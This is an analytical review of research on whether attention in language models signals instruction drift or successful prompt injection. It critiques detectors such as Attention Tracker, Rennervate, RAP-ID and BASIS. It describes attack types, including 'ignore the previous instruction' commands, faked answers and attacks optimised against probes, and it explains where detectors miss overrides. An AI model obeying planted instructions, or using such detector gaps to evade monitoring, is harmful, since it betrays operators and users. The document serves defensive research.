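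*Style Amnesia* (2025) measured attention and drift in the same speech model, Step-Audio 2 mini. When the user had asked it to speak slowly, its average attention to that instruction fell from 8.55 per cent in the first reply to 1.70, 0.90 and 0.59 per cent in the next three, and its compliance fell too. But any two quantities that decline over four turns will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Attention spread evenly over all previous tokens would follow a similar curve, because the conversation gets longer. If each user message took 50 tokens and each spoken reply 500, the instruction's share would fall to 25, 15 and 11 per cent of its first value, compared with 20, 11 and 7 per cent in the model.

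Newer tests leave little doubt that drift happens, but they measure only behaviour. *SEQUOR* (2026) followed models over 50 turns, and compliance declined even when there was a single constraint, given in the first turn. When users added or replaced constraints, compliance fell by an average of 27 per cent between the first turn and the last. The models then also had to keep track of which constraints still applied, so the task may have become harder as well as longer.

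*IHBench* (2026) tested 26 models as voice agents and found that the odds of fulfilling the task fell with each turn for all but two, GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5. The decline was much steeper for open-weight models than for closed ones. At the average rates, a model that succeeded half the time would succeed about 26 per cent of the time after 20 more turns if open-weight, and 42 per cent if closed. Outsiders cannot record attention in the two GPT Realtime models because they are closed. But if their attention to the instructions also shrinks as the text grows, that loss isn't enough to cause drift.

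Drift may have other causes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) presents attention decay as a hypothesis and says that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, may make drift worse. A model may also keep following an instruction without attending to it again. For example, a chatbot told to reply in French could, after ten replies, continue in French from those replies alone.

### What else changes the reading

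Context length is the most obvious confounder, a factor other than compliance that changes the attention reading. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, isolated its effect by adding neutral filler while keeping the question and evidence the same. Attention to the start of the prompt was close to zero throughout the output with 1,446 tokens of context, and substantially higher with 192 tokens. An alarm with a fixed threshold could therefore go off because a user had pasted in a long document.

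Marwah and colleagues combine attention to the prompt with two other signals in an index meant to warn of deteriorating output. They give attention the largest weight because they assume it most directly governs instruction following, but they did not test this assumption. They validated the index mainly on repetitive text, and they say it does not cover departures from instructions unless these show up as repetition. When they used low attention alone to predict severe repetition, the AUROC was 0.307. This is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5, and means that outputs with more attention to the prompt tended to be more repetitive.

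Falling attention may also exaggerate how much of the prompt a model has lost. Xiang measured the trace a prompt leaves in small models' internal vectors and found that, beyond the first few layers, each doubling of the text cut the trace by roughly a third. If attention were spread evenly, each doubling would halve the prompt's share. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing compliant and non-compliant runs only at the same context length, or by dividing each attention reading by the typical value at that length.

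Another problem is that total attention to a long instruction could be high even when the model gives almost no attention to the rule it is about to break. Aleksandrov and colleagues examined attention to an instruction of about 1,850 tokens for labelling online comments. In the three layers they plotted, most of the attention weight went to the opening statement of the task and the format rule at the end, and little went to the criteria for choosing labels in between. An operator with a long system prompt would need to measure attention to each rule separately and check that low attention to a rule goes with breaking it.

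Task difficulty is harder to control for, and it can hide or reverse a real benefit of attention. Qi and colleagues reduce its effect by using only problems the model has already solved, but some of those will still have been harder for the model than others. A cleaner test would sample many answers to one prompt and compare attention in the compliant answers with attention in the rest, at the same point in the text.

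A detector that reads only the last token of the prompt would fail that test by design. Its score depends only on the prompt, so every answer sampled from that prompt gets the same one, whether or not it complies. At best, the detector could estimate how often the model will comply with that prompt.

Finally, averaging over heads can hide a strong signal. Suppose one of 16 heads retrieves the instruction, and its attention to the instruction falls from 0.40 in compliant runs to 0.10 in failures. If the other 15 heads do unrelated work and their attention to the instruction rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the average is 0.119 in both cases. Averaging could have hidden a similar signal in the robot study that found no effect, as *Beyond Linear Decodability* acknowledges.

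Averaging may also help explain why the two text studies found opposite results. The drop in *When Thinking Fails* was clearest in early and middle layers, while Qi and colleagues looked only at the last four. During the same answer, attention to the constraints could fall in the heads that first process them and rise in later ones. Li, Liu and colleagues avoided averaging by plotting a single head, but that doesn't show whether the other heads behave the same way.

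## How do detectors turn instruction attention into an alarm?

Attention Tracker detects prompt injections using a few attention heads chosen in advance, which avoids averaging over heads that carry no signal. Hung and colleagues posted it in 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, and several later teams have compared their own detectors with it. All these detectors look for attacks, not for ordinary lapses such as breaking a word limit. Most of their results are about whether an injection is present rather than whether the model obeyed it.

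### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues recorded attention at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3 8B. Certain heads gave much of their attention to the operator's instruction when the data was clean. When the data contained a planted instruction, these heads shifted some of their attention from the operator's instruction to the planted one, which the paper calls the distraction effect. In every model examined, the heads that showed this effect were mostly in the early and middle layers.

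They also compared several ways of planting an instruction, such as simply appending it, telling the model to ignore what came before, or faking an answer to the original task so that the model moves on to the next one. The types of attack that succeeded more often left less attention on the original instruction, summed over all heads.

This compares types of attack, not single inputs. For example, one type might succeed 40 per cent of the time with an average instruction attention of 0.30, and another 80 per cent of the time with an average of 0.20. These averages would fit the pattern even if, within each type, successful and failed attacks had the same attention. Length may also contribute to the pattern. One attack combines the wording of several others, so it probably adds more text and leaves the instruction a smaller share of the prompt.

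### Choosing the heads

To find the heads that get distracted, Hung and colleagues used a toy task. The instruction was "Say" followed by a random word. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences to serve as clean data, and the researchers turned each into an attack by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. They recorded each head's instruction attention on both sets and gave the head a score:

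$$\text{score} = (\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A)$$

Here $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's instruction attention on normal inputs, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the corresponding values for attacks. Attention Tracker keeps every head with a positive score and calls these the important heads. The constant $k$, normally 4, sets how far apart the two groups have to be for a head to qualify.

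Suppose a head's instruction attention has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.03 on normal inputs, and a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04 on attacks. Its score is (0.60 − 0.12) − (0.20 + 0.16) = 0.12, so Attention Tracker keeps it. A second head's mean also drops a lot, from 0.50 on normal inputs to 0.20 on attacks, but its standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.05. Its score is (0.50 − 0.40) − (0.20 + 0.20) = −0.30, and Attention Tracker discards it because the drop is not consistent enough across inputs.

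The focus score is the average instruction attention over the important heads. If three important heads give the instruction 0.62, 0.48 and 0.40 on a normal input, the focus score is 0.50. If they give it 0.21, 0.09 and 0.12 on an attacked input, the score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.30, Attention Tracker would accept the first input and reject the second. The model already computes the attention weights while reading the prompt, so the check needs no extra run.

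### How well it worked

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that inserts one language task into another, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on a public collection of injections from the company deepset. Prompt-Guard, a classifier from Meta that uses only the text, scored 0.97 on the first dataset but 0.75 on the second.

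These results are good for such a small calibration set. The heads were selected using a toy task with one crude attack, yet they still separated clean from attacked inputs in grammar correction, spam detection and other real tasks. This supports the claim that attention can predict what happens on new inputs, but only in the sense of predicting whether an attack is present.

The deepset collection contains no operator instructions, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" in front of every input. They then tried other texts in its place with one of the Qwen2 models. The AUROC was 0.979 with "Say xxxxxx", 0.965 with "today is tuesday" and 0.967 with the meaningless string "asfdsasd". A model cannot obey or disobey "today is tuesday", so here the focus score can't be measuring whether the model has abandoned its instruction. More likely, these heads attend to anything in the data that looks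 like a command, which leaves less attention for whatever text comes first.

### Why the total is a poor guide

Hung and colleagues varied $k$ with Llama 3 on the deepset collection. The model has 1,024 heads, so the percentages they report correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Selection | Heads kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1,024 | 0.821 |
| $k$ = 0 | 855 | 0.824 |
| $k$ = 1 | 438 | 0.825 |
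| $k$ = 2 | 106 | 0.906 |
| $k$ = 3 | 22 | 0.985 |
| $k$ = 4 | 3 | 0.986 |
| $k$ = 5 | 1 | 0.869 |

If the focus score uses all heads, it is the model's average instruction attention. That average contains some information about attacks, but most heads add noise.

The row for $k$ = 0 shows that about five heads in six gave the instruction less attention on average when the toy task included an attack. Much of that drop could be dilution, because the attack adds text to the prompt. Keeping every head that showed a drop was barely better than keeping all the heads. The improvement came from keeping only heads whose drop was much larger than their usual variation.

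Length seems to matter less for the selected heads. When Hung and colleagues gave Llama 3 increasingly long data with the same instruction, the focus score fell, but far more slowly than the length grew. The drop at $k$ = 5 suggests that relying on a single head is also risky, because no other heads can compensate when that one behaves unusually. All these figures come from one model and one dataset, so another model may need a different cutoff.

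### Telling harmless instructions from hostile ones

Data often contains instructions that the operator would be happy for the model to follow. For example, a grammar tool might return the advice "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant. If the important heads respond to anything that looks like a command, Attention Tracker may flag this advice too.

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort inputs into three groups: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with neither. In one of their examples, the system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops. If a user asks for a function and adds that infinite loops are fine, that instruction is conflicting, whereas adding that the code must not contain endless loops is supporting.

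AlignSentinel uses the attention from the suspect text to the operator's instruction in every head. A 50-token input and a 20-token instruction form 1,000 token pairs, and a model with 1,024 heads has 1,024 attention weights for each pair. One version averages the weights over all the pairs and gives the resulting 1,024 numbers, one per head, to a small neural network. A second version passes each pair's weights through part of the network before averaging, so an unusual pattern in a few tokens is less likely to be lost in the average. In both versions, the network can learn to use each head differently, whereas Attention Tracker picks a few heads and treats them equally.

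Which tokens the attention comes from also matters. Attention Tracker measures attention from the last token, whereas AlignSentinel measures attention from the tokens of the user's text or the tool's output. AlignSentinel may therefore detect the relay tokens that carry an instruction towards the answer.

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a benchmark covering 80 imaginary agents in eight fields, such as shopping and teaching. In each field they trained on eight agents and tested on the other two. With Qwen3-8B, neither version's false-positive or false-negative rate exceeded 1 per cent in any field, although a summary elsewhere in the paper lists average rates of up to 4 per cent for the same model. Attention Tracker made far more errors on the same data.

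A text classifier that Jia and colleagues trained on the same examples also did worse, missing 72 per cent of the conflicting instructions that users gave to teaching agents. But it apparently received only the user's text or the tool's output, not the instruction that text might conflict with. Without the system prompt, nobody could tell whether permission to write infinite loops breaks a rule. Some of AlignSentinel's advantage may therefore come from access to both texts, and a classifier given both would be a fairer comparison.

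Performance fell somewhat on data from other researchers. On a benchmark with short rules such as "no commas", the version that averages first missed 10 to 16 per cent of conflicting instructions, depending on the model, and the other version missed 4 to 10 per cent. On Open-Prompt-Injection with Llama 3.1 8B, the version that averages first raised false alarms on 15 per cent of clean inputs, and the other version on 6 per cent. These error rates are still fairly low for a classifier trained entirely on synthetic text.

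AlignSentinel's output is closer to what an operator wants to know, because it separates instructions that would be harmful to follow from those that would not. But its labels still describe the input, not the model's behaviour.

### Finding the planted words

A detector that rejects a whole web page because of one planted sentence also stops the model from completing the user's task. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rennervate, which tries to find and remove the planted words.

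One detector lets the model write the first 32 tokens of an answer and records how much attention each one gives to each data token in every head. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 32,768 numbers per data token. A small network learns which heads and answer tokens to rely on, and scores how likely each data token is to belong to a planted instruction.

Rennervate then smooths the scores by averaging each one over a window of five tokens. If one token scores 0.9 and its four neighbours score 0.1, the smoothed score is (0.9 + 4 × 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.26, so the stray token no longer stands out. If more than five tokens in a row still look planted, Rennervate flags the input. It can also delete the suspicious tokens and give the model the remaining text.

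Rennervate measures attention to the data instead of attention to the instruction. The two are related because a head's weights sum to 1, but attention that leaves the instruction can also go to an attention sink or to harmless data. Measuring attention to the data shows directly where it went.

Zhong and colleagues trained the detector on about 100,000 examples in which the planted instruction was a simple question, such as what the first month of the year is. On new examples of the same kind, its accuracy was between 97.9 and 99.6 per cent across five models. Deleting the suspicious tokens cut the share of successful attacks on Llama 3 from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent.

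With no defence, Llama 3 resisted about 39 per cent of the attacks, yet Rennervate missed only 0.4 per cent of planted instructions. It must therefore have flagged nearly all the attacks that failed as well as those that worked. That suits a tool that cleans data, but it means the alarm is not evidence of an override.

Waiting for the answer to begin seems to help. With Dolly, another of the five models, accuracy was 80.9 per cent when the detector used one answer token, 93.0 per cent with two and 98.2 per cent with 16. Attention Tracker uses only the last token of the prompt, so it would miss any signal that appears later. The operator has to hold back the start of the answer until the check is complete, which causes a short delay.

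Rennervate was less dependable on tasks outside its training data. In one combination of tasks, the detector for Llama 3 missed 35.3 per cent of planted instructions, and 23.9 per cent of attacks still worked after cleaning. In another, the detector for Falcon raised false alarms on 21.5 per cent of clean inputs. A variant that combined heads and answer tokens more simply scored higher than Rennervate on the original test data (99.5 against 97.9 per cent with Dolly). However, it scored lower on four of the five new combinations, by as much as 12.7 percentage points. Good results on familiar attacks may therefore be a poor basis for choosing between designs.

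Cleaning can also damage the answer. Zhong and colleagues had an automatic judge compare answers to cleaned text with answers to text that had never contained an attack. If cleaning did no harm, each would win about half the time. Answers to cleaned text won 44 to 47 per cent of the time on the original test data, but only 2 to 17 per cent on a grammar-correction task. Rennervate often left behind material that came with the planted task, such as sentences for the model to compare. In grammar correction, wrongly deleting a single word can also spoil the result.

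### A counterfactual in name only

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *RAP-ID*, add two signals to attention to reduce false alarms. Their detector gives each token of the user's text three scores:

- Directive Likeness is high if the token's key vector resembles the average key vector from 50 system prompts.
- Counterfactual Gain is the token's attention to the user's text divided by its attention to the system prompt, averaged over the heads in selected layers.
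- Policy Conflict is high if the model becomes more likely to produce one of about 2,000 words associated with violence, crime and other risks.

For a token $i$, these combine as follows:

$$S_i = 25 \times DL_i \times \log(1 + CG_i) + PC_i$$

The detector raises an alarm if the highest score of any token exceeds a threshold, which is 0.566 for Qwen3-8B.

RAP-ID calculates Counterfactual Gain by running the model once and dividing one attention weight by another. Despite the name, this isn't a counterfactual test, which would run the model again with something changed, such as the suspicious sentence removed, and compare the results. Using a single run keeps RAP-ID fast, but it can't show what the model would have done without the user's text, so it provides no evidence about causation.

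The ratio also depends heavily on length. Suppose attention is spread evenly and the system prompt has 100 tokens. The tenth token of the user's text can attend to 10 user tokens, counting itself, so its ratio is 0.1. The thousandth can attend to 1,000, so its ratio is 10. The logarithm in the formula reduces this increase, but $\log(1 + CG)$ still rises from about 0.10 to 2.40. A long, harmless message could therefore raise the score, unless its tokens look nothing like a system prompt.

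With Qwen3-8B, RAP-ID raised false alarms on 1.35 per cent of inputs in one set of ordinary requests and 2.42 per cent in another. It caught 98.6 per cent of attacks in one benchmark but only 26.2 per cent in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Yang and colleagues explain that short commands such as "Please unlock my front door." produce weak signals, and suggest that restricting which functions the agent can call would handle them better. That may be right, but an operator would particularly want a warning when an agent can unlock a front door.

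They tested what each signal contributes by removing one at a time and keeping the threshold fixed:

| Version | Attacks flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 73.15% | 1.35% |
| Without Directive Likeness | 25.00% | 0.50% |
| Without Counterfactual Gain | 99.85% | 98.45% |
| Without Policy Conflict | 67.50% | 1.25% |

Without the attention ratio, the detector flags almost everything, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the ratio is essential. But the fixed threshold could also explain this result. Take a harmless token with a Directive Likeness of 0.03 and a ratio of 0.25. Its score is 25 × 0.03 × log(1.25), or about 0.17, with the ratio and 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 without it, which moves the token from below the threshold to above it. Removing the ratio raised the scores of harmless inputs, and a higher threshold might have corrected for much of that increase.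 Comparing AUROCs would have avoided the problem because they don't depend on a single threshold.

Adding other signals to attention does not necessarily make a better detector. RAP-ID, which does this, had an AUROC on the deepset collection of 0.876 with Qwen3-8B and between 0.71 and 0.76 with three smaller models from other families. Attention Tracker's original results on that collection were higher, at 0.97 to 0.99, though with different models.

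### A proof about the attention graph

*Spectral Guardrails*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the much stronger claim that a successful injection must collapse the algebraic connectivity of the attention graph, and it reports a proof.

In an attention graph, tokens are points and attention weights are the strengths of the links between them. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses these graphs to look for wrong tool calls, ignoring the direction of attention and combining the heads in each layer into one graph. Algebraic connectivity, written $\lambda_2$, measures how hard it is to cut a graph into separate pieces, and is zero if the graph is already in separate pieces. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each point's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative of each link's strength elsewhere.

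For example, if two instruction tokens share a link of 0.4, two data tokens share a link of 0.4, and each instruction token has a link of 0.1 to each data token, the connectivity is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the links between instruction and data tokens weaken to 0.01, the connectivity falls to 0.04. A model that stopped reading its instructions while processing the data could produce such a drop.

Any proof that an override must have this effect needs a premise connecting obedience to attention weights, because the graph contains only attention weights. Real models need not satisfy the natural premise, which is that a model can obey the planted instruction only if it stops passing information between the system prompt and the rest of the text. With V-Steer, Zeng and colleagues edited a model's stored value vectors and changed which of two instructions it followed. Such edits need not lower any attention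 weight. An attacker may also ask for something extra, such as adding a link to a summary, and the model then has to read both instructions to do both jobs.

Attention sinks pose another difficulty. Suppose every token gives the first one an attention weight of 0.8, and the graph links each pair of tokens by the average of their weights in the two directions. Each later token then has a link of 0.4 to the first, which cannot attend to later tokens. These links alone keep the connectivity at 0.4 or more, even if no other token attends to the system prompt. Connectivity could also fall just because attention had moved away from the sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a closely related Laplacian partly encodes how strongly each token acts as a sink.

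Even if the theorem holds and successful injections lower connectivity, low connectivity would not necessarily indicate an injection. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) describes a similar "global fracture in the attention graph" when models make mistakes in informal mathematical reasoning, with no attacker present. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) found that English sentences in the passive voice sharply reduced connectivity in some models. An alarm based on connectivity alone could go off for either reason.

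The detector in *Spectral Guardrails* combines several measures of the graph from each layer, so its results don't test the theorem directly. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99 across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where wording was least revealing, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for TF-IDF, a decades-old method based only on which words a text contains and how rare they are. *Spectral Guardrails* argues, plausibly, that methods based on wording fail when attackers paraphrase. But if word counts alone can reach 0.951, the benchmark leaves little room to show that attention improves detection. To test the theorem directly, researchers could collect injections that the model obeyed and check whether any left connectivity at its normal level.

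## Does the signal show that an attack has succeeded, or only that one is present?

Most attention-based detectors respond to a planted instruction whether or not the model obeys it. Two studies from 2026 checked what the model did after each attack. Qin and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise attacks and another to recognise successful ones. Gupta and Tembey compared five existing signals on successful and failed attacks. These are the closest tests so far of whether attention tracks adherence to instructions, at least during an attack.

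### One measurement, two probes

BASIS, the system that Qin and colleagues built, uses the attention competition ratio. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with instruction tokens $I$ and data tokens $D$:

$$\rho^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I) + A^{l,h}(D)}$$

The ratio leaves out the weight on markers, so the attention sink at the start of the prompt cannot swamp the other weights.

BASIS computes this ratio for every head at the last token of the prompt, which gives 1,152 ratios for Qwen3-8B. Two linear probes each convert a weighted sum of the ratios into a probability, using learned weights. The presence probe was trained on clean and attacked inputs. The override probe, which Qin and colleagues call a breach probe, was trained only on attacked inputs, labelled by whether the model had obeyed the attack.

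They tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The presence probe separated attacked inputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. But its score separated overrides from other attacks with an AUROC of only 0.707. The override probe averaged 0.953 over the 24 combinations of model and task, with a low of 0.851 for Qwen3-32B on translation.

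Both probes use the same ratios, so attention at the end of the prompt contains information about obedience, but a probe trained to detect attacks mostly doesn't detect it. A single probe trained to recognise overrides in a mix of clean and attacked inputs scored 0.949, so training on outcomes seems to matter much more than having two probes.

For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task and the override probe used 100 to 300. Qin and colleagues also found that the two probes' coefficients were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had little in common. They concluded that detecting an attack and following it are distinct processes inside the model.

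That may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Training penalised large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and the penalty was 60 times stronger for the presence probe. Chance alone would also produce little overlap, since random sets of 10 and 200 heads from 1,152 would share fewer than two on average.

Nearly all the presence probe's coefficients were negative, so a lower share of attention on the instruction pointed to an attack. About half of the override probe's coefficients were positive. Qin and colleagues interpret these as heads that attend more to the instruction when an override occurs, perhaps because they respond to the conflict between the two instructions without resolving it. But when several heads vary together, a positive coefficient on one may only correct for a negative coefficient on another. Either way, simply adding up instruction attention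 over these heads would lose much of the signal.

### Over-refusal

Suppose a shop uses a model to label reviews as positive or negative, and one review contains an instruction to output some other phrase. If the model ignores that instruction and correctly answers "Negative", blocking the review discards the answer and prevents no harm. Qin and colleagues call this over-refusal. BASIS tries to avoid it by blocking an input only if the presence probe detects an attack and the override probe predicts that the attack will work.

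These are the results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks on each version of the operator's instructions. Each version keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

| Operator's instructions | Attacks that worked | Of these, missed by BASIS | Resisted attacks that BASIS blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format, in the user's message | 178 | 8 | 12.4% |
| Moved to the system prompt | 265 | 19 | 8.9% |
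| Tags around the data | 43 | 9 | 9.2% |
| Cue for the answer | 50 | 6 | 6.2% |
| Task repeated after the data | 0 | – | 0.2% |
| Warning to ignore planted instructions | 0 | – | 0.0% |

Used alone, the presence probe would have blocked every resisted attack in the table, as Attention Tracker did. In the last two rows, that means blocking 1,000 inputs without preventing any overrides.

BASIS still makes serious mistakes. With tags around the data, it missed 9 of the 43 overrides, or about a fifth. The paper reports this as 1.8 per cent because it divides by all 500 attacks, including those the model resisted. Translation was also harder than sentiment classification. With Qwen3-32B, BASIS blocked 22 to 38 per cent of the resisted translation attacks, depending on the instructions, and still missed overrides that made up 6 to 19 per cent of all attacks.

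### What the override probe may have learned

The headline AUROC may partly reflect differences between versions of the instructions. Qin and colleagues trained each override probe on all six versions together, and the table shows that attacks succeed much more often on some versions than on others. The later versions have more instruction tokens, some of them right before the answer, which should raise the competition ratio whether or not the attack succeeds. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the version. Based on the counts in the table, a score that depended only on the version would have an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.986 for the override probe on this model and task.

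The results within each version show that the probe learned more than to recognise the instructions. With the plainest instructions, BASIS caught 170 of 178 overrides and blocked only about 40 of 322 resisted attacks. The instructions were the same every time, so recognising them could not have helped it tell overrides from resisted attacks.

It might still have recognised the wording of the attack. The attacks came in six types with three phrasings each, and some phrasings presumably worked more often than others. Qin and colleagues did train presence probes on one type of attack and test them on the rest, with perfect results, but they report no such test for the override probe. They also trained a separate probe for each model and task. This is good evidence for the claim that attention predicts compliance on new inputs of a familiar kind, and leaves open how well it would do on a new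 task or a new kind of attack. (They did try attacks optimised against the probes, some of which weakened the override probe.)

All these attacks also demanded that the model answer with only a given phrase. That makes overrides easy to label, but it means the model either did its task or abandoned it completely. Attention may look quite different when an agent obeys both the user and the attacker, for example by finishing the user's task and also forwarding a private email.

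Qin and colleagues also averaged the override probe's predictions over many attacks to rate how well each version of the instructions would resist attack. Across 144 combinations of model, task and version, these ratings had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the attacks' actual success rate. But they had already run attacks on every version and labelled the results to train the probes, so an operator with the same data could count the successes instead.

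### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, did not train anything on outcomes. They took signals that other researchers had designed for other purposes and checked how each one related to obedience:

- Attention Tracker measures how far attention has moved from the trusted task to the untrusted text.
- The exposure probe of Dong and colleagues reads the model's hidden state just before the answer.
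- A role probe, adapted from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system prompt inside the model.
- PIShield is a classifier trained to separate clean from attacked prompts using the last token's vector.
- J-Lens, a method from Anthropic, translates internal vectors into words, and a classifier then looks for words related to attacks.

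They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Qwen obeyed 800 and Gemma obeyed 569. For each signal, they calculated one AUROC for successful attacks against 1,000 benign inputs and another for failed attacks against the same benign inputs:

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
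| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

A perfect signal of override would score 1.0 on successful attacks. It would score 0.5 on failed ones, because a model that ignores an attack is doing the same thing as a model that never received one. Attention Tracker comes closest to this on Qwen. On Gemma, it has the highest score on successful attacks, and only the exposure probe scores closer to 0.5 on failed ones.

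PIShield and J-Lens show the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and therefore reject a blatant attack, while a subtle one may leave less trace and still work. This is plausible for PIShield, but the J-Lens score also uses the first 20 tokens of the response. Models often describe an attack when they refuse it, so J-Lens may partly be detecting the refusal itself.

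### Why presence detection looked perfect in one study and mediocre in the other

When all attacks were counted, successful or not, Attention Tracker's AUROC in Gupta and Tembey's study was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. In Qin and colleagues' tests it was 1.000 on all six models, the same as their own probe for detecting whether an attack is present. Training on similar examples can't explain the difference between the studies, because in both of them Attention Tracker's attention heads were chosen using a separate toy task.

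The attacks are a more likely explanation. In Qin and colleagues' data, every attack comes after the clean text and ends with the same sentence telling the model to output nothing else. A head that responds to commands near the end of the prompt would easily separate these inputs from ordinary film reviews and news articles. Gupta and Tembey's attacks are more varied, and many are buried in support tickets, chat logs or code. Their benign inputs include technical records and legal text, which may contain language that looks like a command.

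The overall AUROC also depends on the proportion of attacks that succeed. On Qwen, 40 per cent succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.949 for those attacks and 0.691 for the ones that failed, which gives 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794 overall. If 80 per cent had succeeded and the two scores had stayed the same, the overall AUROC would have been about 0.90. Attention Tracker can therefore look like a poor attack detector on a model that resists most attacks, partly because its signal is weaker when the model resists.

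The studies also used different models, and in Qwen3.6 only every fourth layer provides full attention weights. The missing weights probably aren't the main reason the results differ, since Gemma provided weights for all 30 of its layers and did worse. The formula is unlikely to be the reason either, because Gupta and Tembey replaced Attention Tracker's original sum with what is essentially the competition ratio.

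### Comparing successes with failures

Gupta and Tembey infer that attention is closely related to whether an attack takes control of the response. But they compared successful and failed attacks separately with benign inputs, and did not report how well the score separates successes from failures. In principle, the AUROCs from those two comparisons do not determine this. Suppose every successful attack scored higher than 95 per cent of benign inputs, while 69 per cent of failed attacks scored higher than all the benign inputs and successful attacks, and the other 31 per cent scored lower than all of them. The AUROCs would be 0.95 and 0.69, about the same as for Qwen, yet a successful attack would score higher than a failed one only 31 per cent of the time.

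The average scores make such an extreme case very unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Attention Tracker's score on Qwen averaged 0.808 for successes and 0.475 for failures. On Gemma, the averages were 0.771 and 0.522. The two groups do differ, but how well the score predicts the outcome is unknown.

Another concern is that Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks that had failed. They added text presenting the planted instruction as authoritative and put the new version in the dataset if it worked. These new versions account for 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The added text may have drawn attention whether or not it made the attacks succeed.

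But this can't explain the whole result. The AUROC for successful attacks is the average share of benign inputs that each attack outscores. Even if all 234 strengthened attacks on Gemma had outscored every benign input, the remaining 335 successes would average about 0.81. Adding the 234 original failures back to the failed group could raise that group's AUROC to at most 0.69. On Qwen, the 53 replacements could have little effect.

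Other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the scores may reflect wording, length, source or type of attack. For example, if attacks in long documents tended to work better, document length alone would give successful attacks lower competition ratios. This is less of a problem for Qin and colleagues, whose attacks were short and uniform, so the two studies together are more convincing than either alone. A better test would match each successful attack with a failed one of the same type and length in the same document.

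The study also covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format, in which the trusted task comes right before the untrusted content in the user's message. The system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant," so the study measured attention to the user's task. The result may not carry over to a rule in a long system prompt.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, compares successful and failed attacks and includes models from the same two families. Average attention to the planted text was 75 per cent higher in successful attacks on a Qwen model and 60 per cent higher on a Gemma model. But these averages cover the response tokens, and a model has to keep attending to an instruction while carrying it out, so some of the extra attention may be a result of obeying. In at least one other model, the gap was so small that both averages rounded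 to the same number.

*IterInject* (2026) provides some causal evidence. Blocking attention to the planted text in certain middle-to-late layers reversed 32 per cent of 28 successful attacks, compared with 14 per cent for early layers and 11 per cent for late ones. This suggests that attention in those middle-to-late layers helps some attacks succeed, though most still worked without it.

A model that pays less attention to an attack may still follow it. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) compared three defensive instructions for a model that grades students' answers. All three lowered attention to the planted instruction, but some protected the grade much better than others. One explanation the paper gives is that some defences have little chance to affect how the model first interprets the planted text, even if they receive a lot of attention later.

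### Registering an attack and obeying it

The difference between an attack being present and an attack overriding the model's instructions is also clear in agents, which can do damage by acting on planted instructions. Dong and colleagues' exposure probes read hidden states, so they aren't direct evidence about attention to instructions, but they show that a model can represent an attack internally and still obey it.

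In their most direct test, Dong and colleagues had another language model rewrite attacks until they worked, and collected 500 successful runs for each of two target models. With no further training, the probes still identified the turns containing an attack, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. All of these runs ended in an override, so the presence of this information in the model did not prevent the attacks from succeeding.

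Across models, too, the clarity of the exposure signal in the hidden states is evidently a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. The signal was about equally clear in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-2B and GLM-5.2, with AUROCs of 0.976, 0.979 and 0.949, but attacks succeeded in 24.1, 3.0 and 0.4 per cent of runs respectively.

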